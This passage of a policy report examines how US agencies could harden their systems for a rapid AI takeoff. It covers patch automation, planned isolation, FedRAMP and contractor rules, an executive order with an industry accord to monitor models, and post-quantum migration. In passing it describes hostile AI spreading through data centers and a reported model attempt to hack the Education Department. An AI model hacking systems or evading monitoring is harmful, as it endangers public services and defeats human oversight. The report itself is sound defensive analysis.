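Full automation is risky. A faulty update can reach every machine before anyone notices, and a software agent with permission to change every server would be a valuable target for an intruder. Agencies could reasonably start with office computers, which are easy to restore, and keep human approval for changes to firewalls and domain controllers. But delays are especially dangerous for firewalls and domain controllers, and a person still has to install a new physical firewall.

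### Planned isolation

Agencies have reported disconnecting products within a day or two when CISA ordered it. A plan made in advance could save the hours agencies would otherwise spend deciding what to do. It would specify which systems an agency can do without, who may disconnect them on a weekend, how staff will communicate when email is down, and what has to happen before a system comes back online.

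Rehearsals would have to include some real disconnections, because a tabletop discussion is unlikely to reveal that a payment system depends on a login server that staff planned to switch off. DHS could probably require such exercises under its power to impose operational requirements. A long shutdown across the whole government would be harder to justify, given the legal limits on emergency directives.

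The main objection is the harm an outage does. Suppose that disconnecting an agency's public systems for a week would cost $10 million in lost services, while a successful attack would cost $500 million. Disconnecting is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2 percent chance (10 ÷ 500) of preventing such an attack. For an agency that pays benefits, the outage might cost $100 million, which would raise the threshold to 20 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a plan should treat systems differently instead of disconnecting them all on the same warning.

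Isolation is also hard to sustain for the length of a takeoff. An agency might manage without its public website for a week, but probably not for six months. If a cloud provider hosts its email and logins, disconnecting from the internet cuts those off too. Isolation is therefore best used to gain a few days for patching and searching for intruders, and to permanently disconnect systems that never needed the internet.

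### Contractors and cloud providers

The government can extend its rules to some private companies by making compliance a condition of doing business with it. BOD 26-04 does not bind contractors, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* predicts that federal contracting officers will add the directive's requirements to statements of work. Agencies would have to do this contract by contract.

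A single rule for all contractors takes longer to start. The White House's order on encryption, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gave the council that writes federal purchasing rules 180 days, until December 19, 2026, to propose new requirements for contractors. A proposal isn't binding until the council makes it final. In a six-month takeoff, writing the proposal alone could take nearly all the time.

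Cloud rules have moved faster. Six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new vulnerability rules would become mandatory on December 7, 2026, instead of June 1, 2027. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, about ten months before the old grace period would have ended. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules. It considers the old process, which relied on monthly scans, insufficient. With monthly scans, a provider might not find a vulnerability until almost four weeks after a three-day deadline had passed.

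A provider that loses its FedRAMP certification could lose its federal customers, which is a stronger threat than CISA can make against a late agency. The threat is less credible when many agencies depend on the provider, because revoking its certification would hurt those agencies too. In 2018, DHS temporarily excused agencies from the 3DES rule when their email providers were not ready.

FedRAMP also lets providers reduce a flaw's risk instead of fully fixing it, as long as attackers can no longer reach it over the internet or automate the attack. This should help prevent outages, though an intruder who gets inside could still exploit the flaw.

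Commercial customers may benefit when a provider runs the same software for them as for the government. But a data center or AI developer that sells no certified cloud service to agencies faces no penalty under these rules.

### Would a new law help?

CISA would probably need an act of Congress to give orders to private infrastructure, data centers and AI developers in general, and the current administration is unlikely to ask for one. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The June order also specifies that its section on advanced models does not authorize compulsory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order creates a framework for a workable system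 of AI regulation but fails to make it mandatory.

A broad law would also face practical objections. A rural hospital or small water company may not be able to pay for round-the-clock patching. Patching the computers that run a power plant can mean stopping the plant, and CISA exempted such equipment even from its order on unsupported edge devices. Companies that now share information with CISA voluntarily might share less if it could punish them. CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, would have to supervise thousands of organizations instead of about a hundred.

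A law limited to the largest data centers and AI developers would be more practical. There are few such companies, and they have money and skilled staff. They also control much of the computing power that a hostile AI would need. Such a law would do nothing for hospitals or the power grid, but it would close the gap that would most help an AI spread.

### The "super intelligence" order of September 2026

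President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" but does not change CISA's powers. The new term covers the same technologies as the old one under existing law (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*). Existing rules and contracts are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new legal definition. Even a new definition would not affect directives, because DHS's authority depends on a threat to information security, whatever its cause.

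The accord that accompanied the order is more relevant because it covers developers that directives cannot reach. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and use, partly to prevent them from hacking. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would each check that the controls work. However, the accord is a promise by the companies, and CISA has no power to enforce it. Outside checks seem worth having, since Transluce, not OpenAI, reported the attempted hack at the Education Department.

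### Quantum-resistant encryption as a live test

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Because the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, no patch can fix them, and the affected methods must be replaced wherever people use them.

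Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has publicly named those methods or revealed whether the discoveries break or only weaken them. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA is "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

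The replacements already exist because governments have been preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could solve the mathematical problems that common methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve encryption rely on, though none that powerful is known to exist. NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods based on other problems, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these methods. Agencies need them for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program.

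The deadlines come from the president's encryption order of June 22, 2026, and from *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum that OMB's director, Vought (2026), sent to agencies two days later. National security systems follow separate NSA rules. Encryption Consulting, an encryption advisory firm, gives the date those rules start to apply to purchases.

| Systems or organizations | Requirement | Deadline |
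|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | Submit a migration plan | October 22, 2026 |
| Federal civilian agencies | Support TLS 1.3, a newer version of the protocol behind HTTPS | January 2, 2030 |
| High value assets and high-impact systems | Post-quantum key establishment | December 31, 2030 |
| High value assets and high-impact systems | Post-quantum digital signatures | December 31, 2031 |
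| Other civilian systems | Finish migrating, depending on risk and available products | 2035 |
| Federal contractors | Follow NIST's encryption standards, if the planned rule takes effect | December 31, 2030 |
| National security systems | Buy equipment that meets the NSA's rules | January 1, 2027 |
| Private critical infrastructure | None; agencies offer help with planning | None |

Most agencies are probably still at the planning stage. OMB's schedule sets aside 2026 and 2027 for inventories and planning, and 2027 and 2028 for trials and the first migrations. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that plans were due in October. OMB does not appear to have published how many agencies submitted one or how many systems have switched. According to Vought, agencies had already identified old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate.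 Agencies are supposed to start by replacing or retiring the old systems that cannot support the new methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, within about seven months of their statement. Federal agencies have 49 months from the date of that statement to change key establishment on their most important systems. The comparison is a little unfair, since the companies have fewer old systems and have not met their deadline yet. The two companies also joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in supporting a faster migration, but Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) sets no common date.

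The federal schedule is not slow by the government's standards. Agencies took almost four years after OMB's 2015 order to enforce HTTPS on most of their websites, and they now have four and a half years for key establishment, which is a harder job. Even if they finish on time, the work will take longer than the median forecasts for an entire takeoff.

CISA could try to speed this up with a directive, as DHS did for HTTPS with BOD 18-01. It does not appear to have done so as of early December. CISA could also tell agencies privately which methods to replace first, as it does with its unpublished list of unsupported devices.

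A shorter deadline would run into limits outside the agencies' control. Encryption Consulting estimates that the government takes around 18 months to validate an encryption product, so a manufacturer that applied in January 2027 would get approval around mid-2028. The president has told NIST to speed up the process. Some equipment may never support quantum-resistant encryption, and the NSA has warned that agencies may be unable to secure some of what they buy today (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

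Agencies may also have to switch more than once. Separately from the secret findings, Anthropic published research that Johnson describes as finding theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. One is ML-KEM, NIST's standard for key establishment. The NSA has announced no plans to abandon it. OMB lets agencies hedge by using an old and a new method together. When a browser connects to a website over TLS 1.3, this works as follows:

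1. The browser sends the server two pieces of key material, one for each method.
2. The server answers with its own two pieces.
3. Both sides compute one secret with the old method and another with the new one, then combine them into the key that encrypts the connection.

An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic. If someone had a 20 percent chance of breaking the old method and an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the new one, the chance of breaking both would be 1 percent. Vought warns that the combination is complicated and takes a lot of resources, so he treats it as a stopgap.

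The more lasting solution is to make encryption methods easy to change, which Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls the real measure of readiness. OMB's technical guidance puts the choice of method in a configuration file, so that administrators can replace it without waiting for new software. An agency that has done this can respond to the next discovery by changing a setting instead of rebuilding a system. Changing settings for DMARC took agencies months, but that is still much faster than a redesign.

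Delay does more harm with encryption than with most flaws, because a later fix cannot protect data that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now. Suppose an agency's messages must stay secret for ten years and an adversary learns to break the old encryption at the start of 2033. If the agency switches at the end of 2030, the adversary can read eight years of messages that are still sensitive, from 2023 through 2030. If it switches in mid-2027, the exposed period shrinks to four and a half years.
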